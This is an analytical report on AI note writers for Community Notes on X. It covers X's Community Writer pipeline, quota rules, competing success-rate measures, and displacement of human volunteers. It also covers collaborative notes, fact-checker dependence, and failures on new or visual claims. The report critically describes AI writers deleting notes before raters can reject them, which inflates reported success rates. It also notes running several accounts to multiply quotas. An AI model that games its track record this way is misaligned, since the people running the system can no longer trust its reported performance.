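The formula uses only recent notes. Its two-week version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that it doesn't penalize writers for covering obscure posts. A new writer starts with a limit of ten notes a day. If raters reject at least three of a writer's last five decided notes, the limit drops to five a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

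The standards for AI note writers are stricter than those for people. Among notes written by people that had a decision or at least ten ratings, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, for a hit rate (helpful minus not helpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer uses the same interface as outside developers, under the same quotas. It handles a post in four stages:

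1. **Choose.** A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, predicts whether the post will receive a helpful note from anyone. It uses the post's text, its views and replies, and the author's history. The program takes posts from the smallest feeds and those with the highest predictions first.
2. **Draft.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each writes up to three drafts or declines. One is the general model Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has extra training on what raters found helpful. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
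3. **Reject.** One model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Another compares it with the writer's last 100 helpful notes and last 100 failures, looking for repeated mistakes. If the post has pictures or video, a third compares screenshots of the post and the linked pages. A note saying that a photograph of Fennbridge's felled trees came from another country would have to link to a page showing the same photograph.
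4. **Delete.** After publication, the program checks the ratings every 60 seconds. From the third rating onwards, it can delete a note that seems unlikely to succeed, based on how many left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters liked it and what they complained about.

If the program processed a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try the post again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If a note has not yet succeeded one hour or three hours after publication, the program may write a revised version, which it submits only if the changes are substantial.

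Most of these stages predict what raters will like. The drafting models research the facts and the screenshot check tests some of the evidence, but the Notable Post Model learns only which posts end up with helpful notes. It will tend to skip posts that need no note, but also false posts on which raters seldom agree. In the XXL feed, it passed 17.1% of posts. The full feed contained 73.4% of all posts with a helpful human note, and the posts that passed contained 55.8%.

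### Results for June 2026

The Community Writer's share of activity on the platform was:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes rated helpful | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

The Community Writer produced almost four times as many helpful notes per rating received as everyone else combined. Early deletion accounts for some of this, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings. Choosing posts carefully also helps, since a note on a post that few people see may never get the ten ratings it needs in practice.

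The program got these results by discarding most of its drafts. The figures for each feed add up to about 240,000 cases in which it drafted notes, about 40,000 in which it submitted them, and about 3,600 in which raters found them helpful. Raters approved about 9% of what it submitted, and about 1.5% of its drafting attempts led to a public note.

Among notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison, the Community Writer had the highest success rate of the AI writers, but its lead was small and barely statistically significant. Miller and colleagues did not adjust for differences in cost or in the feeds each writer used, so the comparison doesn't show that the Community Writer's method is better.

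### Three success rates from the same notes

Suppose a writer publishes 1,000 notes, and raters find 100 helpful and 13 not helpful. The other 887 remain undecided. The writer's success can be calculated in three ways:

- **Helpful rate:** 100/1,000 = 10%
- **Hit rate:** (100 − 13)/1,000 = 8.7%
- **Success among decided notes:** 100/113 = 88.5%

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The helpful rate is the chance that the public will see a note. The hit rate also includes a penalty for rejected notes. Success among decided notes excludes the 887 on which raters reached no consensus, so a writer with one helpful note and 999 undecided ones would score 100%.

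R Street, a US think tank that favours limited government, uses the last measure for its main comparison, under the name "verdict success rate". Its study covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers and 392,451 notes by people, from September 2025 to 23 March 2026. R Street's counts give these rates (the hit rates leave out recent notes that had no status yet):

| Measure | Invented writer | AI writers | Human writers |
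|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful rate | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Hit rate | 8.7% | 17.2% | 5.2% |
| Success among decided notes | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.5% |

AI writers did better than people on every measure. The real AI writers got their notes shown nearly twice as often as the invented one, but they were almost level with it on the last measure.

R Street prefers this measure because some good notes stay undecided because too few people have rated them. That is a reasonable objection to the helpful rate, but by R Street's count, only 7,040 of the AI writers' 22,499 undecided notes lacked ratings. A filter for sharply polarised ratings had blocked the other 15,459. If those blocked notes count as failures, the AI success rate falls from 88.8% to 26.0%. R Street gives no matching breakdown for human notes, so the 26.0% can't be compared with a human figure.

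The same problem affects R Street's estimate that more ratings would nearly double the number of helpful AI notes. The estimate assumes that about 88% of the 7,040 notes with too few ratings would be rated helpful, adding 6,193. But the polarisation filter would block some of them once enough people had rated them. If they succeeded at the same rate as the AI notes that had already been through the rating process, about 1,800 would be rated helpful.

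### Whether the comparison favours AI

People also write a kind of note that AI writers can't. In R Street's data, 17.6% of human notes were on posts that the note writer considered not misleading, often to argue that no note was needed. X does not publish such notes, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Excluding them would raise the human helpful rate to at most 10.9%, still well below 18.0%.

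Differences between posts probably matter too. Human notes in the data cover everything from politics to cryptocurrency scams, while AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker's trial compared notes on the same posts. Among decided notes, the success rate was 92% for AI and 81% for people, a gap about half the size of R Street's.

R Street may also have missed some AI writers, because it counted only accounts that had approved AI status in March 2026. If an account had lost that status earlier, R Street would have counted its notes as human, which would remove a weak writer from the AI group. This could help explain why Columbia Journalism Review put the AI share of notes at about 10% in early November 2025, while R Street put it at 3.7% for that month. The two may also have counted different sets of notes.

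Early deletion can also bias the success rate among decided notes, raising it without adding any helpful notes. If the invented writer deleted ten of its 13 bad notes before raters could reject them, its score would rise from 88.5% to 97.1%. X's *Delete a Community Note* documents a deletion function in its interface that any AI writer can use. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer's deletions lowered its rejection rate in June 2026.

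It is unclear whether automatic deletion was already running during R Street's period. For deletion to explain the whole gap, AI writers would have had to delete about 1,900 notes that raters would otherwise have rejected, compared with the 718 that raters did reject. A system like the one X ran in June could delete that many. But R Street found an AI advantage in every month from September 2025, when AI writers were just starting, and Li and Bakker's writer reached 92% with no deletion step. Deletion could have raised the 88.8%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

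Individual ratings suggest a smaller difference in how much people liked the notes. Raters called AI notes helpful in 66.0% of ratings and human notes in 62.8%. These figures also compare notes on different posts, but they don't depend on which notes reached a decision. R Street has good evidence that AI notes succeed more often, but its 20-point gap is a poor estimate of how much better they are.

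### Who runs the AI writers

Within weeks of the launch, an AI account had become the most prolific note writer. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than twice as many as any other contributor. Raters had found 174 of them helpful. In May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes, and Indicator described their operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

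That description was wrong for the biggest accounts. The paper and code that X's team published in autumn 2026 showed that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the published notes. In *Briefing*, an article for Indicator, DiResta (2026) counted six accounts using the Community Writer. In September they wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes, whether written by AI or humans.

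This also weakens one of R Street's policy arguments. R Street opposes state AI laws partly because it believes that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, but it acknowledges in the same study that the operators' identities were unknown.

X's accounts follow the same rules as everyone else's, but DiResta points out that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. X also trained CN Grok on Community Notes data, although its terms forbid outsiders from training large general-purpose models on its content.

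The quota applies to each account separately, so running several accounts raises the total limit. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day in June, nearly three times what one account may submit. Miller and colleagues say they use several accounts to test new features without disrupting the main system. Outside developers may have more than one account too.

The rules protect raters from having to review many poor notes, but they also favour writers that are already successful and make it hard for small writers to catch up. A writer with a 5% hit rate is allowed to submit 15 notes a day, which produces at most about 68 net helpful notes in 90 days. That is too few to qualify for the XXL feed or for the live access to ratings that the Deletion Model needs. A writer with a 10% hit rate could qualify in about three weeks.

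Outside AI note writers tend to be much smaller. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* documents one journalist's AI note writer, which covers only US politics, federal policy and election integrity. DiResta runs another for election rumours, described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), and still approves each note before submission. The program often can't read state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

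Having one dominant operator creates two risks. If the Community Writer has a flaw, such as relying too heavily on one type of source, the resulting errors can spread across half of the platform's public notes. And if X changed the system or switched it off, many of those notes would disappear at once. Human raters still decide which notes appear, which limits what X can publish through its writer. But they can only approve notes that have been written, so X now has a large influence over which posts get them.

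### Whether AI notes add to human ones

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Their main evidence is that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between late summer 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes, 30% had only human notes, and 28% had both.

The 86% covers human and AI notes together. Some of the growth may come from X's second scoring model rather than from AI writing, since that model also arrived in late 2025 and requires fewer ratings.

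The 86% increase and DiResta's count can be combined to estimate roughly how the number of helpful human notes changed. Suppose people wrote 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers joined. By September 2026 the total would be 186. X's six accounts wrote 55% of them, or about 102, leaving 84 for people and all other AI writers. Helpful human notes therefore fell by at least 16%. If the other AI writers produced a tenth of AI notes and succeeded as often as X's, the fall was about 28%. These are estimates, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but they suggest that AI more than made up for a decline in helpful human notes.

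### Human participation over time

People kept writing notes after AI writers arrived. R Street's monthly counts average about 2,000 human notes a day in September 2025 and 2,480 in February 2026. R Street concludes that AI was adding notes without displacing people. But AI writers produced only about a tenth of all notes in February, so this evidence comes from before they became dominant.

The June figures are less clear. They imply that everyone except the Community Writer, including the other AI writers, proposed a little over 2,000 notes a day, which is below the February level but close to that of September 2025. The number of helpful notes fell more sharply, from an average of about 170 a day by people during R Street's study to about 120 a day by everyone except the Community Writer in June.

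So people may have been writing nearly as much as before but succeeding less often. This may be because the Community Writer gets to the easier posts first and leaves people with harder ones, or because raters lose interest in a human note once an AI note has dealt with the post. Some volunteers may also have moved their effort to collaborative notes, which the figures exclude. None of these explanations has been tested.

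Community Notes was already having trouble keeping its human writers when AI writers arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, whose data now run to June 2026, found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Both groups' first year ended before or just as AI writers arrived. New recruits have made up for these losses, and the number of people writing at least one note a month settled at around 40,000 in 2024.

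*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful was also falling, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Late summer 2025 was therefore a weak starting point for measuring growth, and human notes might have continued to decline without AI.

AI writers could make the retention problem worse if people give up when their notes don't appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports that contributors who are never published are less likely to continue, but this may be because they write weaker notes or care less about the project. To separate these explanations, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose first note fell just short. The two groups should be similar except that only the first had their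 notes published. They found no clear evidence that publication made people more likely to write again. Having an AI note published instead of their own may therefore discourage newcomers less than the lower retention of unpublished contributors suggests, although the study did not examine experienced writers, who produce most of the successful notes.

### Would a person have written the note?

Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% of posts with only AI notes as cases where people saw the AI note, found it helpful and chose not to write another. That may be right, but it does not show that these posts would have had no note without AI. A post would also have only an AI note if someone was about to write one and stopped because a good AI note had appeared. R Street acknowledges that it did not study how AI and human notes overlap on the same posts.

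The Community Writer is often fast enough that its note could discourage others from writing one. Among posts where both it and another writer left a note in place, its note came first on 60%. That figure excludes any posts where its note discouraged everyone else from writing one.

AI notes are most likely to add to human notes on posts that people would probably have missed, and most likely to displace them on prominent posts that attract many volunteers. Even there, an AI note may help readers by appearing sooner. Displacement would do harm later if experienced volunteers lost the habit of writing notes and were no longer there for the posts that AI writers can't handle.

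X could measure displacement directly by holding back the Community Writer's notes on a random sample of posts. The share of those posts that still received a helpful human note, and how long it took, would show how many AI notes replace human ones and how much time they save. X already lets the Community Writer submit a second note on a random 10% of posts, so the experiment would need little new infrastructure. It would leave some misleading posts without a note for longer, but a small sample over a few weeks would probably be enough.

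## People and models working on the same notes

Volunteers and AI writers can compete for the same posts, but they can also share the work on a single note. With an AI note writer, a model drafts the note and people only rate it. With X's collaborative notes, a model drafts the note and people suggest changes, though the model decides which ones to make. With a writing assistant, a person remains the author and uses the model to search and draft. (Supernotes, which merge notes that volunteers have already written, are a variation on this.)

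### Writing with an assistant

In *CANote*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant of the same name. CANote splits a post into up to four sub-claims, finds up to eight sources and labels each one as supporting or opposing a sub-claim. It then drafts a note in which every sentence links to its sources. The user can correct any of these steps. For example, one participant removed a claim that consisted only of the name Marco Rubio.

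The experiment involved 52 fact-checkers and 52 lay users. Half of each group used CANote, and the other half used an interface that imitated X's ordinary note-writing page. Each participant wrote at least two notes on posts from March 2026 for which X users had requested a note. For comparison, the researchers generated notes automatically with the code that X has published for its collaborative notes.

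| Measure (higher is better, except for time) | CANote | Fully automated | Ordinary page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimOpinion score | 0.09 | 0.08 | −1.71 |
| Helpfulness, rated by eight annotators | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Minutes per note | 5.33 | not compared | 5.96 |

CANote users wrote notes that scored much better on ClaimOpinion, which predicts raters' reactions, and on annotators' judgments of helpfulness. Neither measure tests whether the notes were true.

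Zhang and colleagues also gave the people on the ordinary page a chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, and banned all others. CANote's lead therefore suggests that a structured process works better than access to a chatbot, at least for people who may not have used the chatbot much.

CANote did not save users a significant amount of time. The apparent 38-second saving in the table also excludes waiting time, because the researchers had prepared CANote's output in advance. Generating it takes 55 seconds on average, which would cancel out the saving.

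Lay users gained the most from CANote. On the ordinary page, fact-checkers scored 1.2 points higher than lay users on ClaimOpinion. With CANote, the gap was only 0.29 points and could be due to chance. But the groups were less different than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues recruited both through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and only ten of the 52 "fact-checkers" reported professional fact-checking experience, compared with seven of the lay users.

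CANote's users were more satisfied but reported less control over the writing and a weaker sense that the note was their own. This finding needs confirming, because the paper reports identical test results for a different comparison, between fact-checkers and lay users, and one of the two is probably a mistake. Weaker ownership is still plausible. One participant said the draft needed no editing, although 76% of users edited theirs.

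The automated notes scored as well as those people wrote with CANote. So the experiment shows that CANote helps people write better notes, but not that people improve on what a model would write alone. People may have made the notes more accurate, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy. More than a quarter of users changed at least one label that marked a source as supporting or opposing a claim, and some of those changes could have prevented errors.

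A model can also critique notes that people write. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* cites a laboratory study by Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in which people improved their notes most when an AI argued against them.

### Suggesting changes to a model's draft

Collaborative notes give people less control. An experienced volunteer flags a post, and Grok drafts a note after reading the post, its replies and any existing notes. Other volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes. X's algorithm can score a version once it has five ratings. The system then decides whether to write a new version, taking account of the suggestions, any new developments in the story and whether the change would be more than cosmetic. It replaces a rejected version more readily than a successful one.

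*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, by De, Slaughter and colleagues, analyses every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The dataset contains 19,146 note versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

They used GPT-5.5 to sort about 10,500 suggestions by purpose. In the largest group (40.1%), volunteers challenged a claim, and in another 21.4% they mostly argued about whether the post needed a note or whether the note followed X's rules. Volunteers asked for more context in 15.7% of suggestions, criticized the sources in 7.3%, and objected to AI-written notes altogether in 4.8%. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check.

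Grok handled the comments roughly as a good human editor would. It adopted 37.7% of the suggestions about sources and 31.3% of those about wording or layout, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the personal opinions.

The suggestions that Grok adopted most often were not clearly the most helpful. The researchers examined 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, controlling for the previous version's score. Revisions that responded to a challenged claim gained about 0.085 more in helpfulness score than those that did not, which is large relative to the publication threshold of 0.40. Changes to wording and comments about X's rules had similar effects. For added context and criticism of sources, the estimated gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories were associated with smaller gains, and those from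 people who rate many notes were associated with larger ones.

On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first, and notes with seven or more versions improved the most. Some of this improvement may be due to chance differences in who rated each version. A version can score low because it happened to attract harsh raters, and X tends to replace low-scoring versions. The next version would then usually score higher even if the text had hardly changed. The analysis of individual suggestions is less affected because it accounts for the starting score, but the suggestions weren't assigned at random, so it can't establish that they caused the gains.

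### Why so few collaborative notes appear

Very few collaborative notes reached the public, even after revision. This table compares them with notes that people or AI writers wrote alone in the same period.

| | Collaborative | AI only | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Mean number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

Counting each version as a separate note could explain a little of the gap. If the 1.8% refers to all 19,146 versions, about 345 versions succeeded, so at most 3.3% of the posts had a successful note, which is still far below the other two rates.

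The most obvious cause is a shortage of ratings, which X's algorithm penalises. Under the simplified formula for this penalty, a note that would score 0.60 with unlimited ratings would score only 0.30 with five. The actual shortage is greater than the table shows, because the table counts raters across all versions of a collaborative note and each version needs its own ratings.

Most raters did not return to rate later versions. Among posts with at least two versions, 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. A revision can therefore fix what a critic complained about without gaining that critic's approval, because the critic may never rate it. De, Slaughter and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters of changes and carrying some information from old ratings over to the new version. The second idea needs care, since a rating of a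 sentence that Grok has deleted is weak evidence about its replacement.

The raters were also more active than people who rated other notes, averaging 936 ratings each compared with 252, and their political leanings were more polarised. This probably made it harder for notes to get approval from both sides.

The number of raters can't be the whole explanation, because AI-only notes had about half as many raters as human notes and succeeded more often. As in Li and Bakker's trial, the number of ratings may also partly result from a note's success or failure. The choice of posts probably matters too. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. These posts may have been harder to check, or fewer people may have seen them, but the researchers measured neither. They did find that collaborative notes did worse on every topic, so an unusual mix of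 topics is an unlikely cause.

Even with a low success rate, collaborative notes add something if the posts would otherwise have had no note. About two-thirds of the posts with a successful collaborative note had no other helpful note, which comes to about 230 posts in three months by the most generous count. X's Community Writer produced nearly four times that many helpful notes in an average week of June.

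### Better notes in the laboratory, fewer on X

CANote's good results are compatible with the poor results of collaborative notes because they come from different stages of the process. Zhang and colleagues had annotators judge every note and did not run X's algorithm. On X, a well-written note can still fail because it attracts too few volunteer raters or doesn't win support from both sides.

The CANote experiment generated its automated notes with the published code for collaborative notes, and annotators found them as helpful as anything people wrote with CANote. Grok's drafts are therefore unlikely to be so poor that only 1.8% deserve to appear. However, the experiment used posts for which X users had requested notes, and Grok may do worse on the posts that volunteers flag for collaborative notes.

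People also do different work in the two systems. A CANote user opens the sources, chooses among them and approves the final wording, while a volunteer on a collaborative note types a comment that Grok may ignore. Volunteers on X might produce good notes with an assistant like CANote, but those notes would still need enough raters. The model costs $0.38 per note, so the cost of writing would be a minor obstacle.

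### What professional fact-checkers want

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professionals whose organisations belong to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers against standards such as non-partisanship and transparent sourcing. The organisations work in 41 countries.

Most participants saw community notes as a useful addition to their own work, though one called them "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participants thought volunteers were well suited to quickly correcting simple errors, such as an old photograph presented as new, but wanted professionals to handle claims that are highly contested, need expertise or could cause serious harm. Some also used notes to find out which rumours were spreading.

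They took a similar view of AI. Many already used it to transcribe recordings, summarise documents and find earlier fact-checks, and they thought it could help to draft notes. They worried that it would invent sources, state errors confidently and make mistakes about local politics. Most wanted a person to review AI-written text before anyone published it. X's raters do a kind of review, but they don't have to open a note's sources.

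The interviews took place between May and September 2025, mostly before AI writers joined X, so the participants were mostly using their experience with other tools to predict how AI writers would perform. They also have a professional stake in that performance. Their fear of errors is reasonable, but the interviews don't measure how often AI notes contain them.

Based on these conversations, Bozkurt and colleagues propose a system in which AI sorts flagged posts by difficulty and risk, volunteers handle the simple ones with AI help, and professionals investigate the rest. No platform has tested the whole system. It would depend heavily on accurate sorting, because a harmful claim that the AI classified as simple might never reach a professional.

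### How much notes depend on professional work

Volunteers already use professional fact-checks, but how much they rely on them is disputed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined 664,000 English-language notes on X from January 2021 to January 2025. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful.

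Fact-checking links were more common in notes on subjects such as health, science and scams, and on posts that belonged to a broader false narrative, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. Borenstein and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify about 8,000 posts with helpful notes. They found that 44% of the notes with a fact-checking link dealt with a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, compared with 22% of notes without one. A note is too short to refute a whole conspiracy theory, so it helps to link to an article that does.

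Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, found less reliance on professional fact-checking. Only 3.2% of 671,358 notes in all languages linked to an organisation certified by the IFCN, partly because the other study also counted uncertified fact-checking sites and pages. Of the notes with such links, 12.7% were rated helpful, compared with 8.1% of the rest. In Japanese, 25.2% of notes with these links were rated helpful, more than double the rate for Japanese notes overall, while Italian notes with these links were no more likely to be rated helpful.

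Neither study shows that linking to a fact-check makes a note succeed. Professional fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove, and a volunteer who finds a fact-check may be more careful in other ways. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good notes rely heavily on professional work, but this is stronger than their figures support, since 93% of helpful notes had no such link. Counting links does miss some of the influence of fact-checks, though, because a volunteer may learn from one where a misleading photograph came from and then cite only the original.

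### If there are fewer professional fact-checks

Meta has been one of the largest funders of fact-checking since 2016, but ended its US programme in 2025. Stewart and colleagues cite an IFCN survey in which 30% of organisations expected to publish less as a result, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close. More losses could follow. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta has suggested its work with professionals may end as it tests community notes in the region.

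About 5–7% of visible notes link to a professional fact-check, so that is the share that would be lost directly if every fact-check disappeared and note writers found no substitutes. The losses would fall mainly on notes about health claims and conspiracy theories, where mistakes can do the most harm. They would also vary by language, because 24 languages have only one certified organisation that mainly publishes in them.

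AI note writers may depend on journalists and professional fact-checkers more than volunteer note writers do. In Li and Bakker's trial, AI notes cited Snopes more often than human notes did, and DiResta's writer sometimes has to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish what it can't read itself. A model can quickly search what others have written, but it doesn't telephone a hospital or ask a photographer when a picture was taken. If fewer people do that work, AI writers could face more new claims without good published evidence. They should then decline more often to write notes, or they may write notes based on weaker evidence. Both studies of links predate AI note writers, so they can't show which is happening.

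### Trials on Wikipedia and in newsrooms

Wikipedia editors must support statements with published sources, and several tools help with parts of that job. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes a working model that finds sentences that need a citation but does not check whether an existing source supports the text. An earlier tool, SIDE, suggests replacements for weak citations. According to Scientific American, 21% of a group of Wikipedia users preferred SIDE's suggestions, 10% preferred the existing citations and 39% had no preference.

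Checking whether a source supports a sentence is closer to the work of an AI note writer. A researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began with 300 edits from December 2025 that appeared to add a citation. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* reports that the software could not evaluate almost half of the citations, because some were books with no web address, some were on websites that blocked automated visitors, and for others the text was behind a paywall.

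The researcher then checked 51 of the claims by hand, all from editors with fewer than ten edits. The cited source fully supported about 30% of the claims, partially supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The remaining sources were in other languages or would not open. Experienced editors probably do better, and a volunteer working with other articles found far fewer unsupported claims.

Claims that a source only partly supports are the difficult ones to judge. A sentence saying that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign with a major label, A&M Records, in 1989 contains at least four facts, and a source may confirm only three. Many human editors would still accept the sentence. In a test on 37 claims, a small open model from OpenAI was good at spotting unsupported claims but sometimes rejected acceptable ones over a minor detail. The over-strict judges in the benchmark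 tests made similar errors. Flagging sound work in this way could discourage new editors.

The Foundation's project is still exploratory, and one volunteer's version of the tool had only 14 active users. But editors using Wikipedia's visual editor added citations in 78,460 edits in December 2025. If software could assess half of those edits, it would check nearly one a minute.

Unchecked AI writing can also harm Wikipedia. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* quotes a review of 178 articles that an AI detector had flagged. More than two-thirds contained a plausible sentence that cited a real source but was not supported by it. Because the review covered only flagged articles, this is not the error rate of AI writing in general.

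We have more information about how much newsroom tools are used than about their results. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports more than 140,000 users for a browser plug-in that helps people examine pages, images and videos. That figure indicates demand, but it doesn't measure whether users reach more accurate conclusions.

### Meta, TikTok and the dependence on X

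Meta's system is the largest trial of community notes outside X, but the available results do not report any AI-written notes separately. In September 2026 Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after about 18 months in the United States, or about one published note for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, contrasts the number of notes with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried professional fact-checking labels in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies a professional label to matching posts, while every community note needs its own writer and raters. It does show how much further one professional check can reach when software finds the matching posts.

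Meta says its notes now label twice as many US posts a day as its old fact-checking programme did, but they rarely appear on the posts that fact-checkers choose. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its system is newer and needs time. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, though volunteers may reasonably choose other subjects.

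Researchers can't investigate the difference properly because Meta releases so little data. Its public page links to about 40 successful notes from the past day, although Meta publishes about 240 a day on average. To study the month before the midterms, Mantzarlis had to collect 6,519 notes from a data feed behind that page. The feed leaves out notes that failed, so nobody outside Meta can calculate a success rate or compare good notes that appeared with good notes that did not. No comparable results appear to be public for TikTok's Footnotes.

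X releases its notes, ratings and scoring code, so nearly all the live evidence on AI-written notes comes from X. Its volunteers, its choice of posts and its algorithm all affect the results. The gap between 3.0% and 20.5% suggests that a similar system can perform very differently elsewhere, so an AI writer that succeeds on X might not succeed on Instagram.

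## New, visual and contested claims on live platforms

Some claims are hard to handle on a live platform even with a capable model, and different kinds tend to fail at different stages.

| Claim | Why it is hard | Stage that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| New | No reliable source has covered it yet | Search |
| Visual | It depends on what an image or video shows, or where it came from | Search or judgement |
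| Contested | One political side rejects the correction | Publication |

A post saying that Fennbridge council felled 300 trees last night would be a new claim, because the tree register would not yet record the felling. A photograph of the trunks would make the claim visual as well, and the picture could come from another town or an image generator. If residents who distrust the council rejected any corrective note, the claim would also be contested, and even an accurate note might never reach the public.

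### The Los Angeles vote rumour

One rumour in June 2026 was new, visual and contested. On the night after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated results feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it added the votes for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than the incumbent mayor did.

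DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that, in the first hours, a search could find little except the rumour. Grok described the result as anomalous, with the caveat that the data "might be incomplete". It rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online.

X's tool for collaborative notes misjudged a post with 2.9 million views, which falsely claimed that the count had shut Pratt out. Instead of correcting that claim, the tool drafted a note confirming that the post's genuine screenshot showed a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. Later versions of the note were accurate.

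Even the notes that were correct from the start went unpublished. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one refuted the rumour, citing sources such as the county's official results, but the public saw none of these notes. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but lacked the agreement between the two sides that X's algorithm requires. Raters remained divided even though the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles had reviewed the records and called the claim false.

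The algorithm also withheld eight notes arguing that the rumour was true and the mistaken drafts of the collaborative note. A looser rule might therefore have published errors as well as corrections.

### When no source has the answer yet

DiResta has since had similar problems while running an AI note writer for the November midterms. The program monitors note requests on posts about US elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check each other's work.

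Election claims about fixed rules, such as when polling places close or what identification voters need, are fairly easy to check on official websites. Rumours about recent events, such as a video of a ballot worker doing something odd or a photograph of discarded envelopes, are harder to check. DiResta explains that the same stories return at every election with new locations. A program can learn to recognise these stories, but a new claim's resemblance to an old hoax does not establish what happened at a particular polling station, and some rumours turn out to be true.

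Even after an official has explained an event, DiResta's program may be unable to read the explanation, because social platforms, like many government websites, block automated visitors. The program often can't open an election official's Facebook post that a person could open in seconds, and it could read posts on X only if DiResta paid for access.

These two problems need different remedies. If nobody has investigated an event, an AI writer can only wait. If a county has already published an explanation, the county could let software read the page, or another body could collect such explanations in one place. The US cybersecurity agency CISA did something similar in 2020 with its Rumor Control website, which answered viral claims about the election. It could respond quickly because its staff were in touch with local officials. On election day, those officials are busy running the vote and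 have little time to update websites.

### Images and video

Zesty Walnut Grackle, the most prolific AI writer in the first weeks after the launch, wrote the note that wrongly dated a Boston protest video to 2017. The video, which the US news channel MSNBC posted in October 2025, showed one of that month's No Kings protests. The BBC and NewsGuard, a US company that rates the credibility of news sites, confirmed that it was new.

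According to CJR, raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which led to public accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its coverage. The AI writer eventually proposed another note admitting the error, with a screenshot of the first one. A NewsGuard editor could not remember an earlier case of an unrated note spreading a false claim this way, so such cases may be rare.

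The cause of the mistake is unclear, because X does not see how outside developers build their AI writers, but new footage is hard to check. Checkers often show that a video is old by finding an earlier copy. A new video has no earlier copy, and a similar scene from another year can look like a match.

Other evidence on pictures is mixed. In the live trial, Li and Bakker's AI writer had its smallest advantage over people on posts with AI-generated content. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inconsistent answers and had trouble recognising AI-generated media. Those results are from June 2025, and newer models do much better on some tests. On VeriTaS, which includes images and videos, the best models classified about 90% of claims from early 2026 correctly with web search.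 But professional fact-checkers had already investigated the claims behind the benchmark, so reliable evidence about them was more likely to exist.

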